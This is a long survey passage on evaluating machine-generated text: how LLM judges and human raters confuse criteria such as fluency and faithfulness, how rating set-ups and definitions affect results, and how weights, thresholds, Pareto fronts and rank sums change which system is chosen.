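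GPT-4 was better at lowering the score for the damaged criterion, but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate texts, was the worst at both. More detailed definitions did not stop the models from confusing the criteria, and telling them to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was oversensitive to conflicts between a text and its source. If so, an easy partial remedy is to leave the source out of the prompt when asking about fluency, as Haldar and colleagues did. Without Josh's conversation with Brian in the prompt, the judge has no evidence that Brian prefers other brands. But it may still detect claims that contradict general knowledge, so this would help less with counterfactual inputs such as those in the GEM task.

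*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) offers a small hint of such an effect. A current model, Kimi, judged texts generated from 912 sets of facts, each in a true, a fictional and a counterfactual version. Average scores were lower for the counterfactual version than for the true one, by 0.071 for fluency and 0.049 for faithfulness. But the systems generated a new text for each version, so the counterfactual texts may really have been less fluent.

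Leakage does not always change which system comes out ahead, as the agreement between people and LLM judges about RDFpyrealb and OSU-CompLing showed.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have looked for the same weakness in models more recent than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Haldar and colleagues applied G-Eval's method to 1,600 SummEval summaries using two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts on the 320 summaries set aside for testing, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

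| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The judges scored fluency much more strictly than the experts, who gave 86 percent of all the summaries a 5. One reason may be that the prompt asked the judges to penalise errors in formatting and capitalisation, and every summary in the data is in lower case. Alpha counts such a difference in severity as disagreement, so the negative values for fluency don't mean that the judges preferred badly written summaries. The judges' ranking of the summaries agreed weakly with the experts' ranking, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

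*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) supports this reading. After adjustment for the severity of raters and criteria, people and LLM judges differed less on fluency and relevance than on other criteria. Being equally strict towards all systems would do little harm in a comparison, but it would matter to someone deciding whether a system's English was good enough to publish.

Haldar and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features in the two models linked to the experts' high or low ratings on each criterion. When they repeated the search on two halves of the data, the features for the same criterion overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma 3 and 0.83 in Qwen 3.5. Features for different criteria overlapped by only 0.62 and 0.40. The models therefore respond differently to different criteria, though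 some of that difference may not appear in their scores.

A simple statistical model that predicted the experts' fluency ratings from these features reached an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma 3 and 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. The comparison with the judges favors the features, because the model had learned from expert ratings and the judges had not. Fitting the judges' scores to expert ratings in the same way narrowed the gap but did not close it.

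Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models as judges of news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. They again measured leakage as the drop in a judge's agreement with people when a text's quality is uneven across the criteria. For each of the seven models they ran with G-Eval's method on SummEval, the correlation with human ratings was 0.15 to 0.26 lower for uneven texts, averaged over the criteria, and the drop was significant on all four criteria.

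Larger models agreed better with people but did not leak less between criteria. When judges wrote an analysis before scoring, the average correlation with people over the four tasks rose from 0.27 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.42 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, while the measure of leakage went from 0.17 to 0.18. Choosing the judge with the higher correlation would therefore not give better separation of the criteria.

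Telling the judges not to let other criteria influence them didn't help, just as it hadn't for Hu and colleagues. On SummEval, the leakage grew slightly in all three models that received this instruction. Li and Chaturvedi also tried deleting remarks about other criteria from a judge's written analysis and then asking for a new score. This reduced the leakage by 10 to 15 percent, averaged over the four tasks. Most of the leakage therefore doesn't come from such remarks, or at least not from those the method could find.

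Li and Chaturvedi compared existing texts instead of editing them, so some of what they measured may be due to texts of uneven quality being harder to judge. This is less likely because human annotators agreed with one another about equally well on both kinds of text.

Two other studies from 2026 kept the text the same and changed the criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on one criterion at a time with verdicts on a whole list. The main test used HealthBench, in which each answer to a medical question has its own checklist, averaging 11.5 items. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89 percent of the items, but every verdict stayed the same for only 36 percent of the answers. On a data set with three criteria, scored from 1 to 5, the figures were 70 and 41 percent. Repeating the same prompt changed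 at most 2 percent of the verdicts, so chance explains few of these changes.

A judge should therefore score each criterion in a separate call. This removes one source of interference but doesn't stop leakage from the text itself, which occurred in Li and Chaturvedi's main tests even though the judges scored one criterion at a time.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a harsher test, again with HealthBench answers. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion, so that an answer that had met it should now fail. The judge changed its verdict for only 17 percent of a Gemma model's answers and 32 percent of a Llama model's. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, such low figures suggest that the judge often relied on its general impression of the answer.

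Judges can also miss edits that make a text worse on the criterion they are scoring. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the style, while others changed the meaning, for example from a method that "may improve performance in this basin" to one that improves it "in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At a comparable level of strictness, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered. They were better at detecting when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim sound more certain.

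Such results don't show that people keep criteria apart better than LLM judges do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares twelve LLM judges with human raters who had scored essays on separate traits. In the preplanned comparison, the judges mixed the traits more than people did, but on two other sets of essays they mixed them less. The measured amount of mixing depended so heavily on the essays and the statistical model that the researchers warn against comparing it across studies.

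These 2026 studies make it likely that leakage persists in current models. None of them repeats the experiment in which Hu and colleagues edited texts to change one criterion and checked the scores for all the others, so they don't measure how many fluency points GPT-5.4 would take off for a false fact.

### Checking an evaluator before using it

Automatic scores for each criterion are already useful for finding large differences. If claim checking finds twice as many unsupported claims in one system's texts as in another's, and a separate check shows similar coverage, the first system is probably less faithful. If an LLM judge also rates the first system's language much higher, the two systems are probably a discordant pair, and a developer knows which texts to read. A small difference in fluency between two systems with very different error rates is much weaker evidence, because leakage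 alone could produce it.

A good result on one criterion doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Gemma 3 was the better of Haldar and colleagues' two judges on consistency but the worse on the other three criteria. Results also depend on the task. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall result in Li and Chaturvedi's comparison, but its leakage was 0.20 on news summaries and 0.09 on conversations.

A team with a new criterion or task can run a check with moderate effort. It could take 100 texts from the systems it wants to compare and make two altered versions of each, one with a false fact and one with clumsy grammar. People would confirm that each edit damaged only what it was meant to, and the evaluator would score all three versions on both criteria. If the score changes typically vary by about one point from text to text, the average change would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points,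 which is small enough to detect leakage like that of GPT-3.5, which took 2.80 points off fluency for conflicting facts.

People should also rate some unedited texts on each criterion, because the errors planted in edited texts may be easier to spot than natural ones. The unedited texts should preferably include outputs from systems with opposite strengths, since only these outputs can show whether the evaluator separates the criteria.

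The check also goes out of date as systems improve. The old summaries in SummEval contain obvious errors, such as saying that a pundit came on as a substitute. Li and Chaturvedi found that leakage on SummEval was worse for high-quality summaries than for poor ones, and current systems write more high-quality summaries. Current systems' mistakes are also more likely to be subtle, such as a dropped "may", and the judges in Chen and colleagues' study tended to miss changes like that.

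## Human ratings by criterion: what they add and where they fail

Human judgements have been the standard for assessing nearly every metric and LLM judge discussed so far. But people also confuse criteria, overlook faults and disagree with one another, so their ratings need the same scrutiny.

Separate ratings show each system's strengths and weaknesses, such as RDFpyrealb's faithful but clumsy texts. They can also point a developer to a fault, as the low omission scores did for DCU-ADAPT-modPB. Narrower criteria identify faults more precisely. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) compared three systems that describe restaurants. Crowdworkers ticked one box if a text left out information from the input and another if it added some. TGen came first for missing information and Slug2Slug for added information. Neither team could have learned which fault to work on from a rating of informativeness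 alone.

Researchers can also use ratings by criterion to check what a metric measures, but few do. In the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 53 of the 102 papers that evaluated a system used both metrics and human evaluation, and few of these 53 related the two sets of results.

An overall human rating loses much of this information. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the input lowered it much less, so a system that always answers but is often wrong could still get a good average rating.

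### Scales and marked errors

Raters usually judge a criterion on a scale. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes the five-point scales that were then the usual method in translation. For adequacy, raters decided whether a translation conveyed all, most, much, little or none of the reference's meaning. For fluency, the levels ran from "flawless English" through "non-native English" to "incomprehensible". Raters were not told how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separate one level from the next, so many made up their own rules or used the scale only to rank the translations in front of them.

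Error marking, as in MQM, breaks this judgement into smaller ones about each fault's location, type and severity. Suppose raters judge that two translations of a medicine leaflet both convey "most" of the meaning. The error marks might show that one dropped "twice daily" and the other garbled the manufacturer's address. The scale can't distinguish these faults, although the difference would matter a great deal to a patient.

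Marking errors takes longer than rating on a scale, and annotators often disagree about which words to mark. In a survey that Schmidtová and colleagues cite, researchers named page limits and a lack of tools, time and money as barriers to analysing errors. Scales are also better suited to faults without a clear location, because a summary can be dull or badly organised without containing any phrase that an annotator could mark as wrong.

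### When good writing passes for accuracy

The halo effect is the tendency to let one impression influence judgements of other qualities. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) connects it with a finding from psychology that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. Raters could therefore score a smoothly written falsehood too high for faithfulness and a clumsy but accurate sentence too low.

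Researchers often infer a halo effect from a high correlation between criteria. Callison-Burch and colleagues found such a correlation between fluency and adequacy and suggested that "the distinction might be false". But as with Lim and colleagues' translation data, differences in sentence difficulty could produce such a correlation without any halo effect. The correlation also varies by task. Sai and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy in translation, but most pairs of criteria in the other tasks they examined had correlations below 0.5.

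Experiments give better evidence. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some texts that a model had written for a different request, and told them to judge truth regardless of the request. The mismatch made these texts irrelevant but no less true, yet raters reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Apparently, once raters had decided that a response was bad, they found further faults in it.

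In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotations. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers' marks would therefore rank the ordinary texts as more accurate than the cautious ones, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The researchers' annotations are probably closer to the truth, though they are not a neutral standard because the researchers knew what they were testing.

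Some raters hardly check facts at all. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions with deliberate faults. One answer on stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters compared answers in pairs on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If R is an answer type's rating, then

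expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. For accuracy, crowdworkers gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. By the formula, the correct answers would score only 0.51 against the wrong ones. The experts' ratings were 1040 and 787, which gives an expected score of 0.81. Asking about accuracy separately therefore helped little when raters did not check the facts.

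The experts' language ratings may show a halo effect in the other direction. Among the longer answers, correct ones had a language rating of 1109, those with major factual errors 1010 and those with grammatical errors 992, so factual errors lowered the rating nearly as much as grammatical errors did. The evidence is weak because the experts judged only 200 pairs, about 33 for each of the 12 answer types. The definition of language also included coherence and tone, which absurd advice might reasonably affect.

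### Keeping the criteria apart

The RankME study tested whether raters distinguish the criteria better when the task is set up differently. In one set-up, crowdworkers saw the input and rated informativeness, naturalness and overall quality together. In the other, each criterion was rated in a separate task, and raters of naturalness did not see the input. Three people rated each of 300 texts.

The researchers tried both set-ups with ordinary six-point scales and with RankME, their own method. A RankME rater sees all the systems' outputs together and scores each one relative to a reference sentence, so a text that seems twice as good gets twice the reference's score. The table shows how the ratings correlated.

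| Criteria | Six-point scale, together | Six-point scale, separately | RankME, together | RankME, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The correlation between naturalness and quality disappeared when people rated them in separate tasks. Naturalness and informativeness, the two criteria closest to fluency and faithfulness, were almost uncorrelated even when people rated them together, so there was little halo effect between them to remove. The study both separated the tasks and hid the input, so it can't show which change made the difference.

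The results for overall quality are more troubling for the use of a single score. When people rated all the criteria together on the six-point scale, their quality ratings tracked naturalness but not informativeness. When they rated each criterion in a separate task, the reverse was true. The task setup changed what the quality score measured, even though the texts and the definition of quality were the same.

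The three systems' texts came from a competition described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019). Its organisers also used separate tasks and hid the input from the people rating naturalness. However, they collected ratings only for quality and naturalness, and they expected correctness to influence the quality rating, so neither rating measured faithfulness alone.

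Evaluators can also control the order of the questions. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), a study of programs that turn diagrams of meaning into sentences, had people score fluency before they saw the reference text and adequacy afterwards. This order keeps the reference from affecting the fluency score, but the opinion raters have already formed of the writing can still affect the adequacy score.

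Having different people rate each criterion would prevent a rater's judgment on one criterion from influencing their judgment on another. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups for overall ratings and error marks, but the same people marked all ten kinds of error, and the halo effect appeared among those marks. None of these studies directly compared using one group of raters for all criteria with using a separate group for each.

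Fluency raters don't need the source, so hiding it can keep faithfulness from influencing their scores. Faithfulness raters, however, have to read the text and will notice how well it reads. Checking one sentence or claim at a time, as Min and colleagues' annotators did, should make ratings depend less on a general impression. Hosking and colleagues also recommend precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators, though they expect these to solve the problem only partly.

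### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

Even careful raters can't produce comparable scores if researchers use the same word for different things. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers from two specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion, and used 204 names for these criteria. After comparing definitions, instructions and questions, Howcroft and colleagues reduced the names to 71 distinct criteria.

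"Fluency" had 15 meanings or combinations of meanings, "readability" had 10 and "coherence" had 8. Some papers used "fluency" for grammar, others for resemblance to human writing, and at least one for the quality of content as well as form. A grammatical but false sentence would lose points under the last definition but not under the first. Hu and colleagues also list varying definitions of "readability", which can mean that a text is "well-written, logical and clear" or refer to its rate of word and grammar errors.

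Many papers left readers unable to tell what the raters had judged. They didn't define the criterion in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and they didn't give the question put to raters in 311. In 50 cases, the question combined two or more criteria, such as fluency and grammaticality, so raters had to decide how much weight to give each one.

The figure of 71 is uncertain. When Howcroft and colleagues tested their annotation scheme, even the five annotators who agreed most reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25 in identifying which criterion an evaluation had measured. The researchers attribute this low agreement partly to the missing information.

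Several projects have tried to standardise reporting. In *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (2020), Belz, Mille and Howcroft proposed a classification to help researchers see which evaluations should give similar results. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a mostly multiple-choice form for recording how researchers ran an experiment, with some questions taken from Howcroft and colleagues. In 2024 Belz and others published QCET, a taxonomy of 111 quality criteria. These tools make differences between evaluations visible, but they can't make old scores comparable if nobody recorded what the raters were asked.

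### Agreement and repetition

How much raters agree depends on the criterion and the experimental set-up. The table shows the intra-class correlation in the RankME study. A value of 1 means that raters gave each text the same score, and a value near 0 means that they agreed no more than they would by chance.

| Criterion | Six-point scale, together | Six-point scale, separately | RankME, together | RankME, separately |
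|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Quality | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Raters agreed much more on content than on naturalness. Even with the best method, their naturalness ratings did not distinguish the three systems. The systems may have been equally natural, or the differences may have been too hard for people to detect.

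*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* found a similar but smaller gap in Chinese, with correlations between raters of 0.64 for adequacy and 0.55 for fluency. In Hosking and colleagues' study, by contrast, agreement was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64, and highest for refusals, at 0.94. This is probably because comparing a sentence with a short list of facts is easier than checking a how-to guide against the real world, which takes research. The three studies measured agreement in different ways, so their figures can be safely compared only within each study.

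Low agreement on single texts does not make an average useless. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the correlation between the averages of two groups of k raters:

correlation of averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.3, two averages of three ratings would correlate at 0.56 and two averages of ten at 0.81.

Averaging over more raters cancels out their errors only if those errors are independent, and a halo effect makes them correlated. If all raters score clumsy sentences as less faithful even when they are accurate, adding raters only makes the biased average more precise. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that raters judged the right criterion.

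Repeating an evaluation with other people tests whether its results are stable. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* reports two rounds of crowdsourced ratings for machine translations and summaries. The scores from the two rounds correlated at around 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, about four in five pairs of texts would be ranked the same way in both rounds. Each score averaged 10 to 20 ratings, so by the formula above, the ratings of two individuals may have correlated at only 0.2 to 0.3.

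The second round used four questions instead of about twenty. The researchers also excluded texts with outlying results, which probably raised the correlation. Complexity ratings for translations differed by half a point on a seven-point scale. A gap of that size between two systems evaluated in separate studies could therefore come from the raters or the questionnaire.

### What researchers now ask people to judge

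*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers published at four conferences from 2020 to 2025, and analysed 3,334 of them that dealt with text generation. About 95 percent used automatic metrics. The share with human evaluation fell from 51 percent to 43 percent, while the share with LLM judges rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025.

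After adjustment for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so LLM judges have not simply replaced people. But of 433 papers that used both, 179 reported no comparison between them, although about three quarters of those 179 had measured at least one criterion both ways.

The criteria also differ. The table shows how many papers asked people or LLM judges about each one, after the researchers mapped the criterion names to QCET. These counts probably cover a wider range of tasks than the percentages above.

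| Criterion | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 806 | not in the top ten |
| Relevance to the input | 805 | 438 |
| Factual truth | 778 | 465 |
| Correctness | 694 | 480 |
| Coherence | 630 | 279 |
| Overall quality | 499 | 223 |
| Consistency with the input | 476 | 260 |
| Absence of omissions | 408 | 196 |

Fluency ratings still come mainly from human evaluation, though researchers now ask about fluency less often in dialogue and summarisation, which makes sense when every system writes good sentences. In summarisation, researchers now more often evaluate omissions and factual accuracy, which better match the remaining differences between current systems.

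Translation papers were about half as likely as other papers to include human evaluation, so the field that developed MQM still relies mostly on automatic metrics in its ordinary research papers.

### How many qualities readers perceive

Researchers usually choose criteria before raters see any text. In the German study, they instead tried to find out which qualities readers distinguish. Participants rated 45 translations and 40 summaries on about twenty pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "precise" and "vague". The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, and found four factors for each task.

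| Translations | Share of variance | Summaries | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 53.2% | Linguistic logic | 54.4% |
| Grammaticality | 10.5% | Complexity | 14.3% |
| Complexity | 8.4% | Clarity | 10.6% |
| Transparency | 8.0% | Predictability | 2.6% |

The first factor accounts for more than half of the variance, which gives some support to a single score. The other three together account for a little over a quarter, and a single score could hide differences in them. But the first factor may dominate because readers formed one general impression of each text, or because the texts really were good or bad in most respects at once. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers deliberately chose translations from strong, average and weak systems.

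The number of factors, four, is also uncertain, since different adjectives might have produced three or six. Two factors in each task depend on a single adjective pair, and predictability adds very little.

Readers' ratings can show which qualities of the writing they notice, but none of the factors measures faithfulness, because participants judged the language and were told to disregard the content as far as possible. One summary wrongly says that a nineteenth-century hymn writer became famous as the first ambassador of the People's Republic of China. It scored 3.5 for logic and 3.9 for clarity on a scale from 0 to 6, while a more confused summary scored 2.3 and 2.5.

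### Differences nobody asked about

A list of criteria fixed in advance can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to include. For example, two systems may get the same ratings for fluency and faithfulness even if one irritates experts by addressing every reader as a beginner. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* had to add six criteria to QCET's 111, including empathy, creativity and whether a system refuses requests appropriately. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusals lowered the overall ratings most, and an evaluation of only fluency and faithfulness would have had no criterion for them.

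If people asked for an overall preference consistently choose one system although the criterion scores are equal, the list of criteria is probably missing something. Open comments can help identify it. Hosking and colleagues based their list partly on reasons that raters in an earlier study had given for their scores. Comments are a poor way to measure how common a fault is, though, because a reader who doesn't mention it may have missed it or thought it not worth writing down. To measure that, evaluators can add the possible fault to the list and count it in a new sample.

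Task-based tests measure what readers can do with a text. Callison-Burch and colleagues mention reading comprehension tests as one way to evaluate translations. For the wind forecasts, researchers could ask crews to choose a safe time for lifting cargo, then count the wrong choices. Such a test could detect a harmful difference between two systems even if no one had made it a rating criterion. It could also catch errors in fluent texts that readers would have rated highly.

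But the number of wrong decisions is also a single score. It would show that one forecast system was more dangerous, but not whether its texts were false, incomplete or confusing. The result also applies only to the chosen task, since a forecast that is good enough for planning a cargo lift may leave out information a helicopter pilot needs.

Evaluations rarely measure task performance or collect qualitative feedback. Of the 478 that Howcroft and colleagues examined, 35 did the first and 20 did the second, while 207 had people rate texts directly. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also notes that researchers evaluate almost all generation tasks by asking people about the quality of the text.

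Ratings can't simply replace task tests. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* found conflicting results on how closely ratings, readers' behaviour and metrics agree. It recommends using several methods and reporting how their results correlate. For example, if crews rated one forecast system as clearer but made more mistakes with it, developers would know to check its texts for errors that clear wording had made easy to miss.

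## Choosing a system when the criteria disagree

Even with reliable separate scores for fluency and faithfulness, someone may still have to choose one system, and this is the best practical argument for a single score. A buyer signs one contract, and a developer who tunes a system automatically needs one number to maximise. Both have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another, and a total with stated weights at least makes that decision visible.

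A buyer who needs one system has to know only which system comes first. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, advise evaluators to decide in advance whether they need only an order or also the size of the differences, and whether every pair of systems has to be ranked.

### Weights and the point where the order flips

Suppose two invented systems, Smooth and Exact, have these scores from 0 to 10.

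| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 6 | 9 |
| Exact | 8 | 6 |

If faithfulness has the weight w and fluency has 1 − w, the totals are

Smooth = 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w

Exact = 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w

They are equal when w is 0.6. Smooth leads at any lower weight and Exact at any higher one. For any two systems with opposite strengths,

weight at the flip = gap in fluency / (gap in fluency + gap in faithfulness)

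which here is 3 / (3 + 2). At that weight, one point of faithfulness is worth 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 points of fluency. Buyers may find it easier to say whether they would accept that exchange than to name a weight.

Uncertainty in the scores makes the flip point uncertain too. If Exact's true lead in faithfulness could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 points, the order could flip at any faithfulness weight from 0.55 to 0.67. A buyer who gives faithfulness a weight of 0.8 can ignore this uncertainty, but one who gives it 0.6 has no good reason to prefer either system.

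Equal weights are also a choice, and here they favour Smooth by 7.5 to 7. Scales affect the weighting too. If faithfulness ran from 0 to 100 and fluency from 0 to 10, adding the scores would give faithfulness 91 percent of the weight. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. One system comes last on three tasks but has the best total because it does best on the one task with scores between 10 and 15, and without that task it would have the worst total.

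Averaging metrics can implicitly give more weight to the kind there are most of. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use tools for financial tasks, averages nine metrics, six of which come from LLM judges, so the judges have 67 percent of the weight. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave the two groups of metrics equal weight and, separately, replaced the mean with the median. The median left the same models in the top three and top five, and they concluded that the extra weight on the judges had not produced the ranking. Such a check takes little work, and it would have shown that the order of Smooth and Exact was not stable.

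Someone still has to set the weights. *Dynaboard* (2021), an evaluation platform, converts each metric into units of performance with a default exchange rate and then takes a weighted average. It estimates the default rates from how model developers as a group trade one metric for another. Users can adjust the rates, since their own priorities may differ from those of developers.

### Minimum scores

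A weighted total lets a system make up for false statements with pleasant prose. A buyer who finds that unacceptable can set a minimum score instead. If faithfulness must be at least 7, Smooth is excluded however well it writes. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, a 2022 paper on search systems, describes combining the two methods by removing systems that miss a threshold and then ranking the rest by a weighted score.

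Setting a minimum score for each criterion can also select a system that would not win under any weighting. Suppose a third system, Even, scores 7 on both criteria. Its weighted total is always 7, while the better of Smooth and Exact always has at least 7.2, so Even never comes first. But it is the only one of the three that meets a minimum of 7 on both criteria.

The drawback of minimum scores is that a tiny difference can decide whether a system qualifies. In the GEM task, a minimum of 5.3 for No-Additions would have admitted DCU-NLG-PBN, at 5.31, and excluded RDFpyrealb, at 5.24. Strict minimums may also exclude every system. If RDFpyrealb and OSU-CompLing had been the only candidates, a minimum of 5 on all four criteria would have excluded both.

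A minimum score also requires a scale that means the same thing for every rater. The LLM judges in the GEM task gave much higher scores than people did, so almost every system could pass a threshold meant for human ratings if a language model did the rating.

### Reporting only the Pareto front

An evaluator who doesn't want to set weights or minimums can report the Pareto front and let each user choose from it. This works well when the front contains few systems, as in the English GEM results, where SaarLST was the only one.

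The Pareto front usually grows with the number of criteria. If the criteria were unrelated, about three of ten systems would be on the front with two criteria, five with three and seven with four. Scores on real criteria tend to rise together, which keeps the front shorter, but a long list of criteria can still leave a buyer with most of the candidates.

The front also doesn't reflect the size of a lead. Without SaarLST, DipInfo-UniTo would be alone on the GEM front, because it beats RDFpyrealb on all four criteria. But its lead on omissions is only 0.01 points, so if RDFpyrealb had scored 0.02 higher on that criterion, it would also be on the front, despite being more than a point worse in both Grammaticality and Fluency.

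Garces Arias and colleagues (2024) found that one combination of language model and setting rarely beat another on coherence, diversity and predictability at once. They scored over 1.8 million texts from six models, each with 59 settings for how it picks the next word, for a total of 354 combinations. They made 124,962 comparisons, counting each pair in both directions, so at most half could show a clear winner on all three metrics. The actual share was far below half.

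They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each option's strength from its wins and ties, and got a ranked list. When they compared the top four using a method that can leave options unranked, the arrangement most typical of the individual prompts put none of the four above another. The metrics therefore hardly supported the order of the top four in the ranked list.

### Adding up ranks

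Another way to avoid choosing a scale is to turn scores into ranks. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) rank the systems on each text by a metric, then add up each system's ranks over all the texts. Evaluators can also combine several metrics by adding the ranks each one gives. This method, called the Borda count, quickly approximates the Kemeny consensus, which is the order that reverses the fewest pairwise preferences in the original rankings.

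Ranks keep a metric with unusually large numbers from dominating the comparison, but they discard the size of every gap between systems. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3 if no other system lies in between. Smooth and Exact would tie, with one first place and one second place each.

Rank sums can also change for reasons unrelated to the two systems being compared. The table shows the rank sums for the average human scores in the GEM task. A lower sum is better.

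| | No-Omissions | No-Additions | Grammaticality | Fluency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb, all six systems | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| OSU-CompLing, all six systems | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| RDFpyrealb, without DCU-NLG-Small | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| OSU-CompLing, without DCU-NLG-Small | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

OSU-CompLing is ahead of RDFpyrealb when six systems are compared, but removing DCU-NLG-Small puts RDFpyrealb ahead. The order changes even though no one choosing between those two would want DCU-NLG-Small, which is worse than OSU-CompLing on every criterion.

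Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same problem in a benchmark of language models answering multiple-choice questions. When they ranked models by accuracy, speed and output length, adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 of 57 subjects. Majority voting among the metrics can instead produce a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so none of them could come first. The researchers found such cycles in 51 subjects, but they were searching for examples, so the figure doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary comparisons.

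Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more systems, no rule for combining ranks can guarantee a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, keep any one criterion from dictating the result, and make the order of two systems independent of the others, all at the same time. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and that majority voting works well for some of the patterns they do produce. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted total of raw scores, because the total uses the sizes of the gaps between systems. It would put RDFpyrealb and OSU-CompLing in the same order with or without DCU-NLG-Small. However, someone has to put the scores on comparable scales.

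The way scores are combined can change which system wins. In the 2022 study, Colombo and colleagues compared averaging with two ways of adding ranks on nine sets of generated texts, and in eight of them each method produced a different winner. Their own two-step method gave a more stable ranking when they added or removed metrics, which is useful, but a stable ranking can still reflect priorities that no user has.

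Adding more metrics may also add little new information. The 2023 study measured how often two scores ranked a pair of systems in opposite orders on the same text. The average was 20 percent for two automatic metrics, 16 percent for two human criteria, and 35 percent for a metric and a human criterion. The metrics, which did not include LLM judges, therefore agreed with one another much more than with human ratings. Even a trained model that used all of them rarely correlated above 0.4 with human ratings. Adding up the ranks from ten similar metrics mostly counts the same information ten times.

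### A method that can leave two systems unranked

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs neither fixed weights nor ranks. The method also allows for uneven steps in human ratings, which weighted totals ignore. A difference between two automatic scores may have a definite size, but on a human scale from 1 to 5, the step from 1 to 2 may matter much more than the step from 4 to 5.

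The method considers every function u that turns a text's scores into one number and obeys two rules:

- A text that is at least as good on every score never gets a lower u.
- One improvement counts for at least as much as another if its gain in each automatic score is at least as large and its rise in each human rating spans the other's. A rise from 2 to 5 spans one from 3 to 4, for instance.

System S is at least as good as system T if

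average u over S's texts ≥ average u over T's texts, for every such u

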